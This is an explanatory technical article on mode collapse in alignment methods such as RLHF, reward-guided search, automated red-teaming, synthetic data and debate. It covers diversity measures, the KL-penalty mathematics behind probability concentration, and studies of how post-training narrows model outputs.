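# Mode collapse in alignment tools: how optimization narrows trained models, search, red-teaming, synthetic data and debate

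## What mode collapse means and how it is measured

Mode collapse is a failure in which a generative model, which produces content such as text or images, returns near-copies of a few outputs although many other acceptable outputs exist. It matters in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, because many alignment tools use a model to generate candidates, then score them and favour those that score well.

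ChatGPT showed a simple case of mode collapse in its first months. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked it for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation each time, and collected 1,008 jokes. Twenty-five jokes accounted for 917 of them, and the four most common for about half. A joke about a scarecrow who wins an award for being "outstanding in his field" appeared 140 times.

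Much better models still show this pattern. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four small current models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." About half the stories included a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character named Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words of this kind. The name Elias is about 900 times rarer in a corpus of contemporary novels. One of the four models has public training data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data (everything used after the initial training on general text) contain any of the eleven words, so the model was not simply repeating what was most common in its training data.

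### Modes, policies and the distance between them

The joke count depended on which texts were treated as the same joke. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts, and stripping opening sentences and stray formatting reduced these to 128. Jentzsch and Kersting then merged texts that made the same pun in different words, such as the bicycle that fell over, or could not stand up, because it was "two-tired". A mode here is a cluster of outputs that are alike in substance, such as different wordings of one pun or solutions that use the same method. Mode collapse occurs when a generator's outputs concentrate on a few modes even though other acceptable modes exist. A model that always answers "56" to seven times eight has not collapsed, because no other answer is acceptable. The term comes from work on image generators trained against a critic, a second network that learns to distinguish generated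 pictures from real ones. People began applying it to language models in 2022, during a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

A few quantities make the idea exact. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Its entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. Entropy is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when every output is equally likely. Its exponential reads as an effective number of outputs. Four equally likely jokes give exactly 4; if one of the four takes 97% and the others 1% each, the figure falls to about 1.2. Entropy over exact texts can stay high while entropy over modes is low, because one pun has many wordings.

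To say how far training has moved a policy, researchers compare it with the reference model, the model from which training started. The usual comparison is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The order of the two distributions affects how heavily the divergence penalizes a lost mode. Suppose the reference model tells two jokes equally often and the policy has shifted to 99% and 1%. The divergence is 0.64 with the policy first (the "reverse" direction, which training penalties normally use) and 1.61 with the reference first (the "forward" direction). If the policy drops the second joke, the reverse divergence rises only to log 2, about 0.69, while the forward divergence becomes infinite.

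The forward direction does not necessarily protect variety, though many people conclude from this that it does. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that with common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimal policy for either direction tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region.

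### Five tools with one loop

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. The policy then learns to produce answers that score well.

Search guided by a reward model does not change the generator's weights. The generator produces many partial or complete solutions to a problem, and the search extends or returns those that the reward model scores highest.

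In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes prompts meant to draw harmful behaviour out of a target model, and a classifier scores the target's replies. The prompts that worked become the attacker's training signal or the starting points for its next attempts.

A model writes synthetic training examples, and a filter scores them. Developers then train another model on the examples that pass.

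In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, which may be a person or another model. Training rewards the debater whose answer the judge picks.

The purposes differ a good deal, but each tool generates, scores and favours the winners.

### What mode collapse is not

Mode collapse is different from model collapse, which is the gradual loss of rare content over generations of models trained on the output of earlier models. Mode collapse can appear within one training run on data that people wrote, or in a search that involves no training.

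Low sampling temperature also makes outputs repetitive. Temperature (T) is a setting applied when the model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word). The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. At T = 0.5, a choice between two tokens at 80% and 20% becomes one at 94% and 6%. Setting T back to 1 restores the original probabilities because the model's weights have not changed, whereas mode collapse through training changes the weights themselves. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training, sampling all of them at a temperature of 0.6. Two final models, one trained to reason at length before answering and the other to answer directly, kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety of meaning. The paper also cites earlier work in which raising the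 temperature failed to recover variety lost in training.

Training is meant to remove wrong answers, and this effect is harder to separate from mode collapse. Wrong answers differ from one another in many ways, so a model that stops making mistakes will look less varied even if it can produce as many good solutions as before. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice, once among all sixteen answers to a prompt and once among only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of following instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the drop in variety persisted among correct answers. The share was 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of short programming tasks, and under 10% on another, HumanEval. A drop in variety among all answers can therefore be mostly collapse or mostly the removal of wrong answers, depending on the task, and one can't tell which without measuring the correct answers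 separately.

### Four measures

The oldest measure divides the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n words) by the total number of n-grams. For example, the outputs "time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences in total, of which four are distinct, so they score 0.67. Two copies of "time is a river" would score 0.5. Because the measure compares only wording, "time is a river" and "hours flow like water" get the maximum score of 1.0, even though the image is nearly the same.

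Mean embedding distance is meant to measure how much outputs differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, with texts on related subjects pointing in similar directions, and the measure averages one minus the cosine of the angle over all pairs of outputs. If two of three answers are near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.95, and the third has a cosine of 0.70 with each, the mean distance is about 0.22. The measure becomes less sensitive as variety grows. For m equally common and completely dissimilar modes, it equals 1 − 1/m if each output is also paired with itself. Going from two modes to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

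The Vendi score avoids this flattening. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where an "effective number of species" takes account of how evenly a population is divided. The user first chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for wholly unlike ones, and fills an n-by-n table K with the similarities of all pairs among n outputs. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n are non-negative and sum to one, so they behave like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

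Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 1.75, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1.22. Ninety blue diamonds and ten yellow squares score 1.38, because the second kind is rare. The score depends heavily on the similarity function, and gibberish can score very well, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the score with a measure of quality.

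Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem with success rate p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. Model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but A's pass@10 is 0.999 and B's is still 0.5.

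In practice p is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives estimates that are too low on average. The standard estimator takes n sampled answers, of which c are correct, and computes 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in four and k = 2, it gives 0.5, while using the observed success rate gives 0.44.

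At large k, a model can score well on pass@k by luck. Dragoi and colleagues tested a model on a set of probability exercises that had only 30 different answers. Before they trained it on such exercises, the model already reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 tries. Blind guessing among 30 equally likely answers would succeed 97% of the time within a hundred tries. They propose instead reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts. Neither measure accounts for variety among correct solutions, as *LUMOS* (2026) notes of pass@k, so a model with one memorised proof can score the same as a model with ten.

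### Where the measures disagree

In the Olmo 3 study, diversity measures moved in opposite directions on the same stories. Over training, the reasoning model's length-adjusted score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective stories to about 2.6. A team that tracked only distinct word sequences would have reported a large gain in diversity.

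Embedding similarity is an imperfect measure of how alike responses are. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of model responses for similarity of meaning and of form (layout, length and organisation), and compared the ratings with 25 automatic measures. Embedding similarity of whole responses correlated only moderately with the ratings for meaning (0.417, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking). Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model did better, at 0.606. For form, the correlation was 0.140, too weak to distinguish from chance. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall likeness.

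The choice of measure also affects whether models appear to have grown more alike over time. Qiu and colleagues compared fifteen open models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. The distance between different models fell 10% when measured by whole-response embeddings, but rose by about the same amount when measured by sentence matching. Repetition within a single model, which is mode collapse in the strict sense, increased on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Model size and architecture varied between releases, so the trend has no single identifiable cause, but the results are a good reason to distinguish repetition within a model from resemblance between models.

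Embeddings can also err the other way, by missing real narrowing. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, examined creative writing by models whose training included measures to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged such methods by wording and embeddings, but the paper found that the stories' emotional arcs and types of opening still collapsed. Its preliminary diagnosis is that training exploited and amplified preferences implicit in the feedback. A developer who optimises a diversity score may get stories that vary in what the score measures but still have similar plots.

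Any similarity figure also needs a baseline. The "Artificial Hivemind" paper, which reported that language models converge on the same answers, used a cosine similarity of 0.8 as its threshold and compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. These pairs averaged 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed the 0.8 threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after the correction.

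The same researchers had a model label what time was compared to in each of 750 metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 over all the answers, but 1.9 once they left out answers that offered several metaphors. Even the river's frequency is ambiguous evidence of mode collapse, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity and nobody has collected comparable human answers.

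Measured diversity depends on sample size as much as on the formula. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models. The word "light" occurred in more than 40% of every model's poems, and the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published human verse. Each model also used between about 9,800 and 20,000 distinct rhyming pairs, so the rare modes were still present but hardly ever appeared. A small sample will usually miss such modes, just as if they had vanished. A mode with a probability of one in a thousand has a 1.6% chance of appearing among sixteen outputs and a 63% chance among a thousand. Coverage, the share of the relevant modes that appear in a set of samples, is therefore always relative to the number of samples.

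### Why scoring outputs one at a time misses it

All five tools evaluate candidates mainly by scoring each output separately, and an average of such scores cannot reveal mode collapse because variety is a property of the whole set of outputs. Suppose two solutions each earn a reward of 0.9. A policy that alternates between them has an average reward of 0.9, and so does a policy that now produces only one of them. Pass@k partly avoids this limitation because it groups the results by problem, which is how it distinguishes model A from model B.

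Reading single outputs more closely doesn't reveal mode collapse either, because each may be excellent even when the model produces little variety. The Olmo 3 models whose effective number of stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 also beat the base model in more than 97% of head-to-head comparisons judged by another language model.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) places mode collapse in a wider class of failures in which every measurement in use looks normal while the system is failing. In one case it cites, a study of deployed AI agents, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could expose from failures for which a workable check exists but nobody has installed it. Mode collapse is normally the second kind. The check compares several outputs for the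 same prompt, so a team that stores only one answer per prompt, or only the scores, can't run it on its stored data.

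## Why optimizing for reward concentrates probability

The simplest training objective is a policy's average reward. For one prompt it is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y),

where π(y) is the probability of output y and R(y) is its reward. Take a prompt with three possible outputs, A, B and C, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0. Always producing A earns the same average as mixing A and C, so every policy confined to the top-scoring outputs is optimal, and nothing in the objective favours variety among them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this for verifiable rewards, where a check gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the objective as "completely flat" over this set of policies.

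The objective is neutral between outputs only when their rewards tie. If A earned 1.001, always producing A would be the only optimum, however good C was. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had already called average reward a flawed objective for fine-tuning language models because it leads to "distribution collapse."

### How a small lead grows

Where several policies are optimal, the outcome depends on where training starts and how it moves. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for a simplified policy in which each outcome has its own adjustable score, or logit, z. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ). The advantage aᵢ of an outcome is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Differentiating the average reward with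 respect to zᵢ gives pᵢaᵢ, and log(pᵢ/pⱼ) equals zᵢ − zⱼ, so under gradient ascent in very small steps

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The factor pᵢ appears because a policy produces likely outcomes more often, so they receive more updates. Two outcomes with the same reward have the same advantage, but when that advantage is positive, the more likely one is reinforced more.

Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. Its average reward is 0.96, so A and C each have an advantage of 0.04 and B has one of −0.06. A's logit rises at a rate of 0.02 and C's at 0.004, so both gain on B, but A also gains on C. Under this equation, by the time B has fallen to 1%, A is about 33 times as likely as C, up from 5 times at the start. The policy then produces A about 96% of the time and C about 3%, although they earn the same reward.

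The paper's abstract somewhat overstates the theorem. It describes collapse as inevitable and the log-ratio as changing linearly with the difference in rewards, but the equation also contains the probabilities. If every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the expected movement stops. A's lead over C grows only because B still keeps the average reward below 1.0. The equation also covers only average reward. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus adds its own term to the gradient and can change where training ends up.

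In the same paper, Sinha and colleagues show the effect in an experiment on a grid with two end points of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained a policy with an entropy bonus using GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. The policy found both end points early in training, but by the end nearly all its samples went to the one with 35 paths.

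### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength β, the objective becomes

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π_ref is the reference model. Because R(y) = β log exp(R(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J_β(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The quantities π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) do not generally add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution,

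π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

and substituting it into the objective leaves

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π* itself: the reference model, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. In the ratio of two outputs Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β].

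The same ratio holds for two modes if all outputs within each mode earn the same reward, because their reference probabilities add up.

The table below shows the optimum when A, B and C start with their probabilities under the reference model. The last column gives the effective number of outputs.

| | A (reward 1.0) | B (reward 0.9) | C (reward 1.0) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
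| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 2.4 |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.00003 | 0.17 | 1.6 |

At β = 0.1, B loses half its probability. At β = 0.01, its probability is almost zero, because the factor exp(−0.1/β) falls from 0.37 to 0.000045. C becomes slightly more likely in both cases, but A remains exactly five times as likely as C, as in the reference model.

The example contains both causes of collapse that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues identified in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. B disappears because the ratio between two outputs' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, if two outputs were equally probable before training, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If B really is worse, training has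 worked as intended. But a reward model only estimates quality, and if the gap of 0.1 is an error in its estimate, the optimal policy loses a good mode.

C stays rare for a different reason. Outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. Weakening the penalty can't help, because β drops out of the ratio of their probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation, where the trained policy reproduced a 15-to-1 ratio between two equally rewarded modes. When the rewards differ, β determines whether the trained policy favors the output with the higher reference probability or the one with the higher reward. B and C are equally probable at β = 0.1 / log 4, about 0.072, with B likelier above that value and C likelier below it.

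Using an entropy bonus without a KL penalty removes the reference model from the formula. This eliminates the imbalance between A and C but leaves the exponential gap between A and B. The paper's own fix changes the rewards of good outputs so that the optimum gives them equal probability.

Researchers disagree about whether the preserved imbalance is a fault. GX-Chen and colleagues consider it one because training never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. Dymetman treats the same distribution as the ideal. With rewards of 0 and 1, as β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference model with its invalid outputs removed and the relative probabilities of its valid outputs unchanged. Of all policies that produce only valid outputs, this one is closest to the reference model in KL divergence. On that view, the problem is that training doesn't reach this optimum.

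A real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid. The policy conditions each token only on the previous one, so the third token can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on a single sequence. A policy with this limit can come much closer to the ideal distribution, but only by producing more invalid sequences, and when the penalty is weak, validity outweighs everything else. Dymetman presents the extension to large models as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

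### Why entropy usually falls

The optimum is the end point of an idealised process. Over a single update, the change in variety depends on which outputs the update reinforces. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived an approximation for policies with a separate logit for each action, here a token or a whole response:

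change in entropy ≈ −η Cov[log π(a), π(a) A(a)],

where η is the learning rate, A(a) is the advantage of action a, and the covariance is taken over the policy's own actions. The covariance is positive when likely actions also tend to be the better rewarded ones. An update then adds probability where there is already a lot of it, and entropy falls. Rewarding a rare action does the opposite.

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that rewarding a single token lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the current entropy, and raises entropy if the probability is below that. This threshold is one divided by the effective number of outputs. It is about 0.39 for the reference model in the example, so reinforcing A or B narrows the policy and reinforcing C widens it.

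A competent model usually gives its correct answers more probability than its mistakes, so the covariance is positive from the start. Cui and colleagues trained 11 open base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, by default without a KL penalty. Entropy fell steeply and then continued towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in performance. In a closer test on one 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easier prompts. Entropy can therefore fall quickly even when training is working well.

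Later tests of the relation conflict. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared successive checkpoints from 11 training runs and found that the covariance approximation predicted the direction of entropy change correctly in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between covariance and entropy change. It suggests this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while the training used a different optimizer. Cui and colleagues caution that the steady decline in entropy may not be universal, because other teams saw different patterns with other models or with training data from outside the policy. These experiments also measured entropy over tokens rather than over modes.

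Updates of this kind continue long after they have stopped teaching a model to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), points out that pass@k at large k is nearly at its maximum once a model solves a problem even occasionally. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a pass@256 above 99%. From the first pass through the data onward, most updates in the training it examined went to problems the model had solved at least once in eight attempts. These updates could hardly add to the problems the model could solve, but they could still concentrate its probability on fewer solutions.

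### Does the update rule reinforce too much?

Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn attribute mode collapse partly to how common algorithms calculate the advantage. In their post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a hypothetical model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The algorithm estimates the expected reward and subtracts it from the actual reward to get the advantage. Each word starts with a probability of 50%, and the estimate starts at 0.

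The first "wedding" earns 1 more than the estimate, which raises the word's probability to 73%, and the estimate becomes 1. A "party" then earns 0.5 less than the estimate, so its logit drops, the probability of "wedding" rises to 82%, and the estimate falls to 0.5. The next "wedding" again exceeds the estimate, and its probability reaches 88%. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, so the single fact that "wedding" earns 0.5 more than "party" produces unlimited reinforcement.

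Turner proposed comparing each reward with an estimate of the chosen word's reward instead. Once the algorithm has learned that "wedding" has a reward of 1, choosing it again causes no update, and its probability settles at about 62%. In this simple case, the algorithm adds each word's reward to its starting logit once, which gives the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1 with the starting policy as the reference model. The variant would therefore also keep that policy's imbalance between equally rewarded outputs.

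Commenters on the post objected that the estimate swung only because Turner had set its learning rate to 1, and that the usual cause of collapse is too little exploration. They are right that collapse can happen without the swings. With an exact estimate, the advantage of "wedding" is half the current probability of "party", which is always positive, so the logit of "wedding" keeps growing, though more slowly. This also supports Turner's broader complaint that a small, fixed difference in reward can keep reinforcing the same output without limit.

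The experimental results were mixed. Einhorn trained a tiny transformer with a two-token vocabulary to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, where alternating between cooperation and defection earned the most reward. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm, learned to alternate immediately. The variant kept a mixed strategy, but its behaviour differed between trials and seemed to drift slowly towards choosing both moves equally often, which would preserve variety only by ignoring the reward. A planned comparison on text adventure games failed because the language models never learned to play. Turner later added that evidence had led him to think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed when he wrote the analysis.

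### When rare outputs never come up

The equations above describe average updates, but a real training run estimates each update from a few samples. Cui and colleagues, for example, sampled eight responses per prompt. An output with a probability of 10%, like C, is missing from 43% of groups of eight. If such a group contains both A and B, the update raises A's probability relative to C's without any evidence that C is worse. C is overrepresented in other groups, but the errors need not cancel out. An output that gains probability by chance is sampled more often, so it receives more updates.

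*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) isolates this effect by simulating two modes with the same reward and the same starting probability. Over 50 trials for each group size, their probabilities diverged during training, generally further with groups of 8 than with groups of 32. The paper also examines modes that had become so rare that a group would contain fewer than one example on average. With a KL penalty of 0.01 or 0.05, the probability of a typical mode this rare fell rapidly towards zero and stayed there.

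Random genetic drift is a similar process in biology, in which a gene variant spreads or dies out in a finite population by chance, even if it doesn't affect survival. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) derives an equation for a simple policy in which sampling noise has the same mathematical form as genetic drift, with actions in place of gene variants.

A policy trained only on its own samples can also miss an output that is better than anything it currently produces. In an extension of their example, Turner and Einhorn suppose that "We had a party at Chuck-E-Cheese" earns a reward of 2. The optimal policy would favour this sentence, but training can reinforce it only after the policy has produced it at least once. That may never happen, because earlier updates have already made "party" unlikely.

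### Separating the three sources

Developers can't tell from a collapsed model alone whether the objective, the learning dynamics or finite sampling caused the collapse. The objective is the easiest to check. With only the rewards and reference probabilities of some good outputs, developers can use the ratio formula to calculate before training whether the optimum is narrow. If it is, better optimization will only produce the narrow distribution more reliably.

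Dymetman isolated the learning dynamics from the other two sources of collapse by giving the policy in the three-token example enough context to represent the ideal distribution and calculating every gradient exactly, without sampling. Under a weak penalty, the policy still collapsed because the steep early gain from validity steered it towards a few sequences. Training did not reach the optimum, which was broad. Selecting the best of n samples from a fixed model avoids this source of collapse because no weights change, though it still favours outputs with slightly higher rewards.

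When finite sampling causes the collapse, repeated runs from the same starting point can lose different modes, and sampling larger groups should result in fewer modes being lost. Larger groups will not widen a narrow optimum, and changing the reward cannot reinforce an output that never appears in the samples.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with equal reward for either answer, at several strengths of KL penalty. All but one of the runs without their fix ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already gave more often. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the objective does not explain a complete collapse unless the base model hardly ever answered 2. It also cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because the optimum would still have favored 1. Chance in sampling, amplified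 by the learning dynamics, is the more likely explanation for those runs.

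## Loss of diversity in models trained on human feedback

Developers usually turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers. Preference training then makes it favour the kinds of answer that raters prefer, using either RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers and so needs no separate reward model. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Later measurements showed that much of the loss of variety is already present after SFT, before training uses any reward, although early reports had attributed the loss to RLHF.

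### The dispute over text-davinci-002

The argument began with *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI GPT-3 model. Asked "Are bugs real?", the model nearly always replied that the question had no single answer, often giving each successive token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When the researcher changed words in the middle of the answer about bugs, the model usually drifted back to the same ending. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the output soon became nonsense.

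The post attributed all this to RLHF, but its author added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. A reply, also from Conjecture, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four prompts asking for random numbers.

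The reply did not rule out RLHF as a cause of collapse, because it measured entropy over the next token. Commenters pointed out that stories can vary a good deal from word to word and still all end the same way. *Mysteries of mode collapse* had already linked to such a case, in which an OpenAI policy trained to produce positive sentiment steered its stories towards wedding parties whatever the prompt. The exchange did establish that a model can collapse without RLHF. But text-davinci-002 was fine-tuned on top-rated outputs, which also involves generating candidates, scoring them and favouring the winners, so it is not a clean example of collapse without selection.

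### An early controlled comparison

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF on the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. For summarising Reddit posts, they trained the SFT model on about 120,000 posts with summaries and the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons, then ran PPO with a KL penalty of 0.05. For following instructions, they used existing models trained in much the same way. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks one of sixteen SFT outputs, to separate the effect of having a reward model from that of training against it.

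"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" measured variety by sampling 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1. It counted distinct word sequences, compared embeddings, and used a classifier to judge whether sentences from different outputs implied or contradicted one another. RLHF models gave substantially less varied answers to a single prompt than supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models did. On some measures, their answers to different prompts were also more alike, which suggests that RLHF models write in a similar style whatever the prompt.

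Although RLHF reduced variety, its models coped better than SFT models with unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts. Their lead grew as the inputs moved further from the training data. A developer who replaced RLHF with SFT to keep variety would lose some of this ability.

The comparison was between RLHF and SFT models, so it did not show how much variety SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, measured the change in variety at each step of a controlled pipeline. It found that supervised and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of complete outputs. A test of next-token entropy, like the one in the Conjecture reply, can therefore give a different result from a test that compares whole texts.

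### Following Olmo 3 through post-training

Olmo 3 allows a finer comparison because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released checkpoints from each training stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, fiction and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt, with about 500 prompts for most tasks.

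The checkpoints fall into three groups. Think models reason at length before answering, and Instruct models answer directly. Both were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives the average change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

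| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues connect Think's early loss to its training data. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT rewards a model for matching its examples, so if the teachers' answers cover a narrow range, the student learns to produce a similarly narrow range. Diversity fell in this stage by 45% on a test of instruction following and by 80% on one set of news summaries.

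Instruct's figure for SFT is the net result of two rounds of training. Its developers started from the Think model after SFT and trained it on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. This second round recovered a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed. DPO then removed much of what remained. For example, on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, DPO reduced Instruct's variety by 53 percentage points and Think's by only 8. The researchers explain that when a model has already collapsed, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to its usual answer, so DPO has little to push apart.

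Think and Instruct lost diversity at different points in training but finished at similar levels, so broader data seems to have delayed the loss more than prevented it. The evidence for the teachers' role is only suggestive, because the two lines also differ in their starting points, subject matter and whether the examples contain reasoning, and nobody has yet retrained Olmo 3 with only the number of teachers changed.

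Reinforcement learning slightly increased Think's variety on most tasks, perhaps because Think had little variety left to lose. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's variety by 37 percentage points, just after DPO had increased it by 21.

To test whether reasoning before answering was itself narrowing the answers, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip it by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. They conclude that variety did not recover on any task, but their own figures show that it did for summaries of Reddit posts, where the final Think model's mean distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. A judge model preferred them to the reference summaries in 12.5% of cases, down from 38.2%, so much of the added variety may have come from bad summaries. The conclusion is much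 better supported for mathematics, programming and value questions.

Wrong answers also add to the base model's variety, but they explain only part of the gap on tasks with checkable answers. On GSM8K, the base model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of every 16, and these contained 1.7 effective modes. Think gave about 15 correct answers out of every 16, but these contained only 1.3 effective modes.

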